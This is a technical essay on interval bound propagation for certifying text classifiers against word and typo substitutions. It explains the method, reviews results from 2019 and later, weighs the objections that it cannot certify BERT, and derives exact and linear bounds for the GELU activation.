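# Limits of interval bound propagation for certifying transformer models

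## How interval bound propagation certifies a text classifier

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving that a neural network gives the same answer for every input change that a given rule allows. Starting from bounds on the input, it computes a lower and an upper bound for each number inside the network, layer by layer, and then checks the bounds of the output. The method came to language from image classification, and in 2019 two research groups used it to certify small text classifiers against changes of words or letters. By then BERT, a much larger pretrained language model from Google, had set new records on eleven language tasks. Researchers soon reported that IBP fails on BERT because of its activation function, how it splits words, and its depth. How much of that is right depends on what happens to the bounds at each step, which can be worked out by hand.

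### Attacks and certificates

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical failure of a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. A normally trained model labelled a review negative when the reviewer had "finally found" a worse movie, but positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered". An attack is a search for replacements like this. A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that review, but a failed one shows only that this search, with this many steps, found nothing.

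An input that survives an attack may still not be robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that withstood 200 steps of projected gradient descent with 10 random restarts. This standard attack repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the network's error. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limits on pixel changes that the network classified as a two.

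In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) measured how much testing with an attack can overstate a text classifier's robustness. They used a sentiment classifier that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on the examples that an attack finds. They allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The classifier kept 74.9% accuracy under an attack named HotFlip, but only 25.8% when they tried every permitted combination of typos.

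They could do this because three typos is a low limit. The worst sentence in their test set had 206 variants with one typo, 21,116 with two and 1,436,026 with three. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, let the attacker change every word at once. Each word has a substitution set, which contains the word itself and the words that may replace it, so the number of variants is the product of the sizes of the sets. A hundred words with one alternative each give 2¹⁰⁰ variants, about 10³⁰. For the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median number of variants was 10³¹ and the maximum was 10²⁷¹. A machine that checked a billion variants a second would take about 300 trillion years to check the median review.

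One shortcut is to make the model treat all interchangeable words as the same word, so that no swap can change its prediction, but a sentiment classifier would then lose distinctions it needs. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would fall into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", because chains of similar words connect them.

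A certificate has to cover every allowed variant of an input without checking each one. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a proof covering every allowed change. It is a lower bound on the model's real robustness, since a proof may fail even when no allowed change causes an error. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since the attack may miss a change that does. The gap between the two bounds is the remaining uncertainty about the model's real robustness.

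### From a set of words to a box

A neural network reads each word as an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers. For each coordinate of the embedding, IBP takes the smallest and the largest value that any word in the substitution set has there:

ℓⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all words w in the set,

where φ(w) is the embedding of w. The result is a box: one interval per coordinate, with no record of how the coordinates depend on each other. A review of 200 words gets 200 boxes, and between them they cover every combination of substitutes, however many there are. Where a word has no substitutes its box shrinks to a point.

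The box contains the embedding of every allowed word, so the bounds are sound, meaning that anything proved for the whole box holds for every allowed input. The box also contains many points that are not word embeddings. These extra points can widen the bounds, which prevents the method from certifying some predictions that no allowed input would change. A bound is loose if it is wider than the true range, and vacuous if it is so wide that it certifies nothing.

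### Carrying the box through the layers

The small classifiers of 2019 consist mostly of two operations in alternation. An affine layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix of weights W and adds a fixed vector b (a convolution is a special case). Gowal and colleagues describe the incoming box by its centre μ = (ℓ + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − ℓ)/2. The rule for the outgoing box is then

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W| r,

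where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The centre travels as an ordinary input would. Each input coordinate can push an output up or down by at most its radius times the size of the weight between them, and in the worst case all the pushes go the same way, so they add up. Suppose that x₁ lies between 0 and 1, that x₂ lies between 1 and 3, and that the layer computes 2x₁ − x₂. The centre is 2(0.5) − 2 = −1 and the radius is 2(0.5) + 1(1) = 2, which gives the interval from −3 to 1. Trying the extremes directly gives the same answer.

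After the affine layer, the network applies an activation function to each number separately. If the function never decreases, its smallest and largest outputs come from the smallest and largest inputs, so IBP only needs to apply the function to the two endpoints. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the interval from −3 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 1. The same rule covers the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

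Both rules are exact for any single output, meaning that the output reaches both ends of its interval somewhere in the given box. The method loses precision afterwards, when it combines the output intervals into a new box and computes the next layer's bounds from that box alone.

The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. IBP computes an interval for each logit. For the worst case, it takes the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. If the true class still has the highest logit, the network classifies every allowed input correctly, and the example is certified. With two classes, the test often uses a single margin that is positive when the prediction is correct, and the example is certified if the margin's lower bound is above zero. The whole process takes about as much computation as running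 the network twice.

Gowal and colleagues refine this last step by subtracting the rival class's row of weights from the true class's row and bounding the difference in logits directly. Suppose that a hidden value h lies between 1 and 2, and that the true class has the logit 3h and its rival 2h. The true class always wins by exactly h. But bounding the logits separately gives intervals from 3 to 6 and from 2 to 4, so in the worst case the true class gets 3 and the rival 4, and certification fails. Subtracting the rows first gives h, which is at least 1, so the prediction is certified.

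### The dependency problem

That example is a case of a more general effect, which also appears at the input. Suppose a word and its only synonym have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The margin is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the word and 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the synonym, so swapping them changes neither the margin nor the answer.

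For the same example, IBP uses a box in which both coordinates range from 0 to 1, so its centre is (0.5, 0.5) and its radius is 0.5 in each direction. The affine rule gives the margin a centre of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the margin's interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5. Because this interval includes negative values, IBP cannot certify the model, even though the model is safe.

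The value −0.5 occurs at the corner (0, 0) of the box, which doesn't correspond to any word. In the real data x₂ is always 1 − x₁, but the box records only a separate range for each coordinate, so this relationship is lost. The dependency problem is the widening that occurs when interval arithmetic treats related quantities as if they varied independently. The simplest example is x − x for an x between 0 and 1, where the answer is always 0 but interval arithmetic returns the interval [−1, 1].

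Huang and colleagues avoid the loss of precision at the first layer by forming the box after that layer instead of before it. Over a set of points and everything between them, an affine function takes its extremes at the points themselves, and an increasing activation function leaves the extremes where they were. They can therefore pass each substitute through the first layer separately and take the smallest and largest results. In the example, both words come out at 0.5, so the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.5 and the prediction can be certified again.

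When an attacker can make several substitutions at once, there are again too many points to pass through the first layer individually. Huang and colleagues therefore write the embeddings of the whole sentence as one long vector x₀ and list the shifts d₁, d₂ and so on that each single substitution would cause. If the attacker may make up to δ substitutions, they multiply every shift by δ and take the region spanned by x₀ and the stretched points x₀ + δdᵢ. This region contains every sentence with k ≤ δ substitutions, because a weighted average that gives each of the k corresponding stretched points a weight of 1/δ and x₀ the remaining weight equals x₀ plus the k original shifts, which is the altered sentence. The number of points to pass through the first layer is then only the number of single substitutions plus one. The drawback is that each stretched point lies δ times as far from x₀ as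 the single substitution it comes from.

Jia and colleagues do something similar for individual words. They send each word's fixed, pretrained embedding through a learned layer before they draw the box, so that training can transform the embeddings so a box fits them well. When they left out this layer or drew the box before it, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set. With the box drawn after the layer, the network reached 72.5% on a sample of that set.

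Neither device works once a layer has mixed information from several words, because the layer's output then depends on the combination of substitutes chosen for those words. From that point on, interval bound propagation can only use boxes.

### Training a network for its own bounds

Applied to an ordinary network, IBP usually certifies next to nothing. The method became useful when researchers started to train networks for it. IBP training minimises

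L = κ · loss(z, y) + (1 − κ) · loss(ẑ, y),

where y is the true label, z stands for the ordinary logits, ẑ for the worst-case logits from the interval bounds, and κ for a weight between 0 and 1. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the true label a low probability. The first term rewards accuracy on the unchanged input. The second can never be smaller than the loss on the worst allowed input, so pushing it down pushes down a ceiling on the damage an attacker can do. Since the bounds come from ordinary matrix products and activation functions, the usual gradient method can minimise the whole expression.

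Unlike IBP, adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst example that an attack has found. This loss is a lower bound on the true worst case, and the resulting networks are hard to certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes today's leading methods for image classifiers as mixtures of the two. These methods still use IBP, but they give up a strict upper bound during training and leave the proof to a separate verifier afterwards.

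Gowal and colleagues found that during training the weights move to values at which the boxes stay narrow. But the training is sensitive, so they had to introduce the bounds gradually. They begin with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and lower it slowly to 1/2 while the permitted change to the input grows from zero to its full size. Huang and colleagues take κ down to 0.25. Jia and colleagues grow the word boxes from a point to their full extent. When they used full-size boxes from the start, the certified accuracy of a recurrent network fell from 62.5% to 43.7%. Oddly, fixing κ from the start as well brought it back to 62.0%, so the exact schedule may matter less than the first result alone would suggest.

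### What the 2019 experiments achieved

Jia and colleagues tested models on two tasks. On IMDB, the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. On SNLI, it labels pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker may change only the second sentence. Each word's substitution set holds up to eight near neighbours, taken from word vectors that keep antonyms far apart. At test time, a language model also removes substitutes that make the text too improbable.

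The models were small. The simplest, a bag of words, averages or sums the embeddings and passes the result through two or three layers. The others for IMDB put a convolutional network (CNN) or an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads word by word, before the averaging. Another model for SNLI compares the two sentences using attention. Each model was trained three ways, normally, with IBP, and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly altered copies of every example. The attack was a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 altered texts and recombines them over 40 rounds.

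The table gives the results of Jia and colleagues in per cent, with accuracy under attack first and certified accuracy second.

| Task and model | Normal training | Data augmentation | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
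| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

The abstract on the ACL Anthology page for Jia and colleagues' paper gives different figures for the same experiment on IMDB, with 12% for normal training and 41% for data augmentation. The abstract in the published paper gives 8% and 35%, which match the values in its table.

The two bounds nearly meet for the IBP-trained CNN, whose true robustness on the thousand test reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the CNN trained with data augmentation, it is between 0.3% and 35.2%. A better attack might lower the upper bound, or a better proof method might raise the lower one, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

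IBP training lowered accuracy on unchanged text. The CNN's accuracy on reviews fell from 89% with normal training to 81% with IBP training, and the bag-of-words model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 83% to 79%. The IBP-trained CNN scored only 86% even on its own training data, lower than the normally trained CNN scored on reviews it had never seen, and making the network deeper or wider did not help. An epoch of IBP training took two to four times as long as a normal one, but certifying a thousand reviews took only 5 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the attack.

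In the IMDB experiments, the attacker could not replace words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary, so a model could have been certified by relying on those words. Jia and colleagues therefore deleted them from the reviews. This was fair, but it means that all the IMDB certificates are for reviews without those words, which narrows the results and may make them look slightly better.

Huang and colleagues used even shallower networks, with one small convolutional network and a few fully connected layers, on short film-review sentences (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and news items. They allowed up to three substitutions in the film-review sentences and two in the news items, few enough to check every training method exhaustively. On film reviews with typos, the IBP-trained model scored 73.1% under the exhaustive check, down from 74.2% on unchanged text, while the adversarially trained model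 scored 25.8% under the same check. With synonyms instead of typos, the advantage almost disappears, with 76.5% for IBP training and 74.6% for adversarial training. The synonym sets were much smaller, giving at most 5,136 variants per sentence for three changes, and an attack is less likely to miss a damaging change when there are fewer to search. IBP training seems to be worthwhile when the space of changes is large.

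Huang and colleagues also tested why IBP does badly on models trained without it. They suspected that the embeddings of synonyms lie too far apart, so the region between them starts out large. Switching to embeddings that pull synonyms together raised the share of sentences that IBP could certify for a normally trained model by up to 33.2%. Their networks had few layers, and they expected the bounds to loosen as layers are added. They listed networks with self-attention as future work.

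### The parts of a BERT-like encoder

Self-attention is the core of BERT. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in two sizes. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers, 110 million parameters, and a vector of 768 numbers for each position in the text. Text goes through the following parts in order.

A subword tokeniser first splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually one piece, while a rarer word such as "flightless" becomes two, "flight" and "less". The tokeniser also puts a special marker at the front of the text, which the classifier uses in its final step.

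Each piece then receives an embedding, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the piece itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence when the input is a pair. If every substitute for a word is a single piece, the box is the same as in the word-based classifiers, except that it is shifted by the position and sentence vectors, which are fixed.

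The 12 layers all have the same structure, which BERT takes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The first half of a layer is self-attention. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of all positions, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output at that position is the average of all the values under these weights. Each layer of BERT-base does this 12 times in parallel, in 12 attention heads with different matrices. The centre-and-radius rule covers the queries, keys and values, which are affine functions of the vectors, but not the dot products or the averaging, where both factors depend on the input and so both have intervals. Jia and colleagues needed additional rules for products and for softmax to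 certify their attention model.

Next comes a residual connection, which adds the input of the attention step back to its output. Layer normalisation follows. For each position it subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. In the notation of *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021), with X for the vectors that enter the layer, the first half amounts to

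X_A = LayerNorm(Attention(X) + X).

The second half is a feed-forward layer. For each position separately, it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 with an affine map, applies an activation function and maps the result back to 768. The 2019 classifiers could use ReLU as the activation function. BERT uses GELU, which multiplies x by the standard normal cumulative distribution function of x. GELU falls to a minimum before it rises, so the simple endpoint rule does not cover it. Another residual connection and layer normalisation complete the transformer layer.

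After the twelfth layer, a classifier built on BERT takes only the vector for the [CLS] marker at the front of the input and applies one more affine map to get the logits. The certification test is then the same as for a bag-of-words classifier, but the box has already passed through 12 rounds of attention, 12 feed-forward layers and 24 layer normalisations.

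## The claim that interval bounds cannot certify BERT, and the views against it

In 2019, Robin Jia, Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang helped certify small text classifiers trained with interval bounds. In 2020 they co-wrote a paper that ruled out this kind of training for BERT. Others have since repeated the claim, often for different reasons. Verification researchers respond that the problem is with interval bounds rather than transformers. Another group wants certificates that ignore the network's internals, and a 2025 position paper questions whether certificates of any kind make a model secure.

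### The three-part objection

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) set out to protect BERT against typos. Their attacker may alter each word once, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but the first and last letters must stay in place. Under these rules, the four words "the movie was miserable" have 431,842,320 variants. They gave three reasons for not comparing their defence with certified training.

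One obstacle is subword tokenisation. A typo can turn a single-token word into a string that BERT's tokeniser splits into several tokens, so the variants of a sentence differ in length. An interval box needs a fixed list of coordinates, but one variant may have five vectors and another eight. Jones and colleagues raise the same objection to adversarial training with projected gradient descent.

Jones and colleagues also argue that computing bounds is "intractable" because BERT's activation functions are not monotonic. GELU does fall outside the endpoint rule, and Huang and colleagues assume a monotonic activation when they state their first-layer bounds. Finally, Jones and colleagues cite Gowal and colleagues for the point that the bounds loosen as a network gets deeper, which hurts the accuracy that training can certify.

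Someone who found a rule for GELU and a way to box sentences of different lengths would still have to propagate the box through 12 layers. Certified training also has to run again for every task and restricts the architecture, while Jones and colleagues wanted a defence that they could build once and put in front of any model.

But the passage gives no measurement for BERT, and the paper's introduction instead calls the bounds "vacuous" for models of this kind. The two descriptions can't both be true of the same bounds, since someone has to compute a bound before finding it vacuous. Jones and colleagues also extend their claim to *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which had already computed bounds for networks with self-attention.

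### Three meanings of "does not work"

Read most literally, the claim means that nobody can compute an interval bound for BERT. This would be true if some operation in the network had no rule for turning input intervals into a sound output interval. A single such rule for that operation, even a loose one, is enough to refute the claim in this sense.

Interval bounds can also fail at the input, when the allowed changes do not fit into a box. Whether they fit depends on the attacker and the tokeniser, not on the later layers. For the same BERT, interval bounds might be usable when the attacker swaps synonyms that are all single tokens, but not when the attacker inserts letters.

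Finally, the bound may be valid but vacuous. A classifier's probability for the correct class always lies between 0 and 1, so the interval from 0 to 1 is a sound bound for any network, but it certifies nothing. Real bounds can fall anywhere between this interval and the true range. Their width depends on the weights and on the size of the substitution sets, so showing that they are vacuous requires measuring them.

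How tight interval bounds are depends heavily on how the model was trained. Jia and colleagues grant that the bounds may be loose in general, but they rely on training to tighten them, as it did for their convolutional network. A vacuous bound on a BERT that wasn't trained to have tight bounds is therefore weak evidence about what such training could achieve.

A vacuous bound also doesn't show what caused it. Ataei (2026) points out in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that a weak certificate looks the same whether the method is loose or the model is fragile.

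### How later papers changed the reason

In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) object that IBP works only on continuous inputs. They write that the 2019 papers therefore had to start from word embeddings instead of sentences, which makes the method inapplicable to models that read characters or subwords. This objection is broader than the one about sequence length, and I think it is less convincing.

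BERT also turns every piece of text into a vector, and Huang and colleagues had already used IBP to certify classifiers against swapped letters, which leave the length of the text unchanged. The argument is stronger on model structure, because IBP needs a rule for every kind of layer, while SAFER needs only the model's outputs. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) still repeats, without qualification, the claim that IBP is limited to word-level models.

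Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, attribute the problem to depth, writing that interval bounds can loosen exponentially with the number of layers. They list their one run of IBP on BERT without a result. The rate of loosening matters, because bounds that widened by only a few per cent per layer would still be usable after 12 layers. Their own method still uses IBP, but on a shallow encoder placed in front of BERT.

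Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, trace the problem to the box that IBP uses. Ideally, IBP would track the convex hull of a word and its substitutes, which consists of their embeddings and everything between them. That shape is difficult to propagate through a deep network, so IBP propagates a box that loosely encloses it. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the method is hard to scale to BERT, which is a weaker claim than calling it "intractable".

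In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) make a narrower claim, that bounds through the attention layer are relatively loose. They list this among the limitations of their work, citing Shi and colleagues. They also plan to apply their IBP-based method to transformers, which suggests they think the bounds can be computed.

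The argument has now moved from the first two kinds of failure to the third. Zhao, Zeng, Wang and their colleagues all describe bounds that are valid but too wide. This claim is easier to defend than the original objection, but it needs numerical evidence and no longer singles out GELU or the tokeniser.

### Tighter bounds in place of boxes

Verification researchers agree that interval bounds are too loose for transformers, and conclude that tighter bounds should be used instead. Shi and colleagues name two obstacles that are not on Jones and colleagues' list. The first, cross-nonlinearity, is that attention multiplies and divides numbers that both depend on the altered words. The second, cross-position dependency, is that the output at each position depends on the inputs at all positions.

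They use linear relaxation, which keeps each value between two linear functions of the altered embeddings and so preserves some of the dependence that a box loses. For x − x, a linear bound keeps the x in both terms and gives exactly zero. On this view, an activation function that falls and then rises poses no special difficulty, because any two straight lines that enclose it over the relevant interval are valid bounds. Shi and colleagues report significantly tighter bounds than IBP gives.

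Shi and colleagues were solving a somewhat different problem from Jones and colleagues. They let the embeddings of chosen words move a small distance in any direction, so the number of vectors never changes. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) applies bounds of this kind to lists of synonyms, with a limit on how many words the attacker may replace. Neither setting includes typos that add tokens.

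People in this camp also disagree about how far the approach has come and what limits it. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) tightens the bounds on softmax and certifies more inputs on small attention blocks, mainly where softmax causes most of the looseness.

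Ataei argues that the real difficulty is the product of a query and a key when both can vary. For a single attention head whose tokens range over boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient method to solve every instance. If the attacker chooses from a list of tokens, an efficient exact method exists. Replacing the list with a box can therefore make an efficiently solvable problem NP-hard, as well as loosen the bounds.

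This result doesn't rule out IBP, which doesn't compute the exact worst case and can still return a sound bound quickly. The easy case also doesn't extend far into a network like BERT, because the first layer already mixes information from several words. Ataei also criticises linear relaxation, because methods that bound one operation at a time add up worst cases that may not all be possible for the same input.

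### Certificates that ignore the internals

Ye and colleagues avoid propagating bounds through the network by using randomised smoothing, which certifies a model's majority answer over many randomly altered inputs, with a stated statistical confidence. The method only has to query the model, so it does not have to account for GELU, attention or depth, and it applies to BERT as readily as to a small convolutional network. Jones and colleagues also avoid propagating bounds, but they put their defence in front of the model, where it reduces the many variants of a sentence to a few that they can check one by one.

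Ye and colleagues treat the model as a black box, which limits how strong their certificate can be. They prove that their bounds are the tightest possible given only how often the model gives each of its two leading answers on the randomly altered text. A better certificate would need more information about the model, which methods like IBP are designed to use. The proof applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original BERT.

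Zeng and colleagues also object that earlier certificates, including those from SAFER, require the defender to know the attacker's list of synonyms. Real attacks may use tables with up to 50 synonyms for a word, generate replacements with BERT, or misspell words. Zeng and colleagues therefore limit how many words the attacker may change, but allow any change to those words.

This removes one assumption, but a certificate against every change of two words also covers replacing "good" with "bad", which may reverse the correct answer in a short review. When it does, a model whose prediction stays the same under all such changes is wrong on some of the changed reviews.

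### What a certificate establishes

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) doubt that useful bounds for BERT, if someone obtained them, would make the model secure. According to them, a certificate gives only the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently, although people often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, meaning an input altered to fool the model. A model can be wrong about the input it receives, and in deployment nobody has the correct label to check against, so an input that an attacker has already altered can have its own certificate. In their extreme example, a classifier that always gives the same answer certifies every input but has low accuracy.

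Cullen and colleagues add that a certificate covers only the kind of change it assumes. For example, suppose a proof covers changes to a vector of 768 numbers up to a Euclidean distance of 1. An attacker who shifts every number by the same amount leaves the protected region once the shift exceeds 1/√768, or about 0.036. Similarly, a proof that covers listed synonyms doesn't protect against typos. They also warn that certificates can guide attackers by showing where no adversarial example lies, and that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other precautions, with what they call security theatre as the likely result.

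One reply, which Cullen and colleagues discuss, is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this but expect the false sense of security to do harm. They also concede that a prediction cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified limits, and a better reply starts from there. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified not to change. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have every prediction certified, but on a test set split evenly between two classes its certified accuracy would be only 50%. If future reviews resemble the test reviews, certified accuracy estimates the share that the model will classify correctly under any allowed attack, even if nobody knows which reviews an attacker has altered.

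The concession also helps with a single input, provided that the attacker's rules are symmetric, meaning that every allowed change can be undone by another. A certificate for the altered text then also covers the original, so the model must give both the same answer. An altered text that did change the answer can't have such a certificate unless the attacker broke the rules. Ye and colleagues assume symmetry for their synonyms, but not all substitution sets are symmetric. In those of Jia and colleagues, one word can be among another's eight nearest neighbours without the reverse being true.

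Neither argument helps if the model was wrong about the original text, or if the attacker uses words outside the list. The position paper and Zeng and colleagues have the stronger case on the second point, since a defender can rarely restrict an attacker to a synonym table.

### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is over three factual questions. The first is whether GELU prevents anyone from computing a bound or just needs a different rule. The second is whether a box can hold variants with different numbers of tokens. The third is whether interval bounds become vacuous in a deep transformer because boxes lose the dependence between values, or because nobody has trained the weights to keep the bounds narrow. Derivations can settle the first two questions, but the third also needs experiments.

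The rest of the disagreement depends on what people want from a certificate. Proving something about BERT itself, with no chance of statistical error, requires analysing the network and accepting whatever looseness remains in the bounds. Smoothing avoids that analysis, but it certifies a smoothed version of BERT and carries a small risk of a false certificate. Both approaches require deciding in advance what the attacker is allowed to do.

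## Whether non-monotonic activations make the bounds intractable

Jones and colleagues called bounds for BERT "intractable" because its activation function, GELU, is not monotonic. GELU(x) is xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It is close to x for large positive x and to 0 for very negative x, and it dips below 0 in between.

### Where the endpoint rule fails

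Suppose the input to a GELU lies between −2 and 0. GELU(−2) is −2 × 0.0228 = −0.046 and GELU(0) is 0, so the endpoint rule gives the interval [−0.046, 0]. This interval is too narrow, because the function falls to about −0.170 near x = −0.752.

This is worse than a loose bound because the interval leaves out values that the network can produce, so a proof that uses it can be false. Suppose a classifier's margin is GELU(x) + 0.1. The endpoint rule gives a lower bound of 0.054 on the margin and certifies the prediction, but at x = −0.752 the margin is −0.070 and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

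The word "intractable" implies something stronger, that no affordable rule covers GELU.

### The exact range

The slope of GELU is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the normal density. For positive x both terms are positive, so the function rises. For negative x, the derivative of the slope, φ(x)(2 − x²), is negative to the left of −√2 and positive from −√2 to 0. The slope therefore falls from near zero to −0.129 at x = −√2, then climbs to 0.5 at x = 0, crossing zero exactly once, at m ≈ −0.752. GELU falls everywhere to the left of m and rises everywhere to the right.

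A function that falls and then rises has no peak in the middle of an interval, so its maximum is at one of the ends. Its minimum is at m if the interval contains m, and at one of the ends if it does not. For an input between ℓ and u, the exact bounds are

upper = max(GELU(ℓ), GELU(u)),

lower = GELU(m) ≈ −0.170 if ℓ ≤ m ≤ u, and min(GELU(ℓ), GELU(u)) otherwise.

Bounding GELU over an interval takes two evaluations of the function, the same as the endpoint rule for monotonic activations, plus a comparison with a stored number. BERT-base applies GELU 3,072 times in each of its 12 layers, for a total of 36,864 times per token. The extra comparisons take very little compute relative to the matrix products, so non-monotonicity does not make this step intractable.

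The rule also works for IBP training. The bounds change smoothly as the ends of the interval move past m. While the interval contains m, the lower bound is constant, so no gradient flows through it, but the same is true of ReLU whenever its input interval includes negative numbers.

The stored minimum must be that of the function the model actually computes. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) defines GELU as 0.5x(1 + tanh[√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³)]), a close approximation to xΦ(x). The minimum of xΦ(x) is −0.16997, but the minimum of the approximation is about −0.17004. A lower bound rounded to −0.17 is therefore sound for xΦ(x) but very slightly unsound for the approximation.

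The same reasoning applies to SiLU, also called Swish, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. Its slope has the same sign as 1 + x + eˣ. That expression always increases with x, so SiLU also has a single turning point, at about x = −1.278, where its value is about −0.278.

### Sound rules that lose precision

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general method. Its interval step assumes activations that never decrease, so the paper uses a classical theorem, the Jordan decomposition, to rewrite those that do. The theorem expresses any locally Lipschitz function (roughly, one that is nowhere infinitely steep) as the difference of two functions that never decrease. Replacing the original activation with this pair leaves the network's output unchanged and doubles the number of activation variables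 in that layer.

GELU can be written as the sum of two parts. The first stays at −0.170 up to m and follows GELU from there on. The second falls from near 0.170 on the far left to zero at m and stays at zero, so it is the negative of a function that never decreases, as the theorem requires. For x between −2 and 0, the first part ranges from −0.170 to 0 and the second from 0 to 0.124, so their sum lies in [−0.170, 0.124].

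The lower end is exact. The upper end is too high because it combines the first part at x = 0 with the second part at x = −2. This is the dependency problem again, but it is mild because the second part never exceeds 0.170, so the split never widens a GELU interval by more than that. Li and colleagues reduce this looseness by cutting each activation's range into small steps, and prove that the error in the final margin shrinks in proportion to the width of the widest step.

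A much cruder option is to treat GELU as the product of x and Φ(x) and multiply their intervals. For x between −2 and 0, Φ(x) lies between 0.023 and 0.5, so the product interval is [−1, 0], almost six times as wide as the exact range. The bound is loose because a value of −1 would require x = −2 and Φ(x) = 0.5 at the same time, but Φ(x) is 0.5 only when x = 0.

The table compares the rules for an input between −2 and 0.

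| Rule | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints only (unsound) | [−0.046, 0] | [−0.238, 0] |
| Exact range | [−0.170, 0] | [−0.278, 0] |
| Rising part plus falling part | [−0.170, 0.124] | [−0.278, 0.040] |
| Product of two intervals | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] |

The multiplication rule gives loose bounds even on narrow intervals. For inputs between −1.1 and −1, its interval is about four times as wide as GELU's true range. For positive inputs the rule is exact, because both factors increase with the input. Anyone who runs IBP on BERT with this rule will get needlessly wide bounds wherever GELU's input can be negative, and might blame interval arithmetic when the cause is the software's use of this rule.

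### Bounding GELU between two lines

Even when the interval for GELU is exact, the bounds on later steps can be loose. Suppose x lies between 1 and 3 and a later step computes GELU(x) − x. The exact interval for GELU is [0.841, 2.996], so interval arithmetic gives [0.841 − 3, 2.996 − 1] = [−2.159, 1.996], but the true range is [−0.159, −0.004].

Linear relaxation gives a far tighter bound here. On this interval, GELU lies above the line 1.077x − 0.236 and below the line x. Subtracting x from both lines shows that GELU(x) − x is at least 0.077x − 0.236, which is never below −0.159, and at most 0. The resulting interval, [−0.159, 0], is nearly exact.

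Finding such lines takes more work than finding an interval, because each line has to stay on one side of the curve across the whole input interval. GELU bends upwards between −√2 and √2 and downwards outside that range. Where a curve bends upwards, a chord (the straight line between two of its points) lies above it and a tangent lies below it. Where it bends downwards, the reverse holds. An interval that includes −√2 or √2 contains both kinds of bend, so a chord or tangent may cross the curve within it.

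*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) constructs linear bounds for GELU as part of GenBaB, a verifier that combines such bounds with a search that repeatedly splits intervals. If the input interval contains both negative and positive numbers, the upper bound is the chord between the two ends of the curve. The curve is less steep than the chord at the left end and steeper than it at the right end, so it never rises above the chord, even where it bends downward.

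The lower line is a tangent, and the difficulty is choosing where it touches the curve. GenBaB uses binary search to find two tangents, one passing through each end of the curve. Any tangent that touches the curve between their points of contact is a valid lower bound. The verifier can pick the one that gives the tightest bound on the network's output, which may not be the one that fits GELU most closely. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, it contains at most one change of curvature, and an older method for S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid applies.

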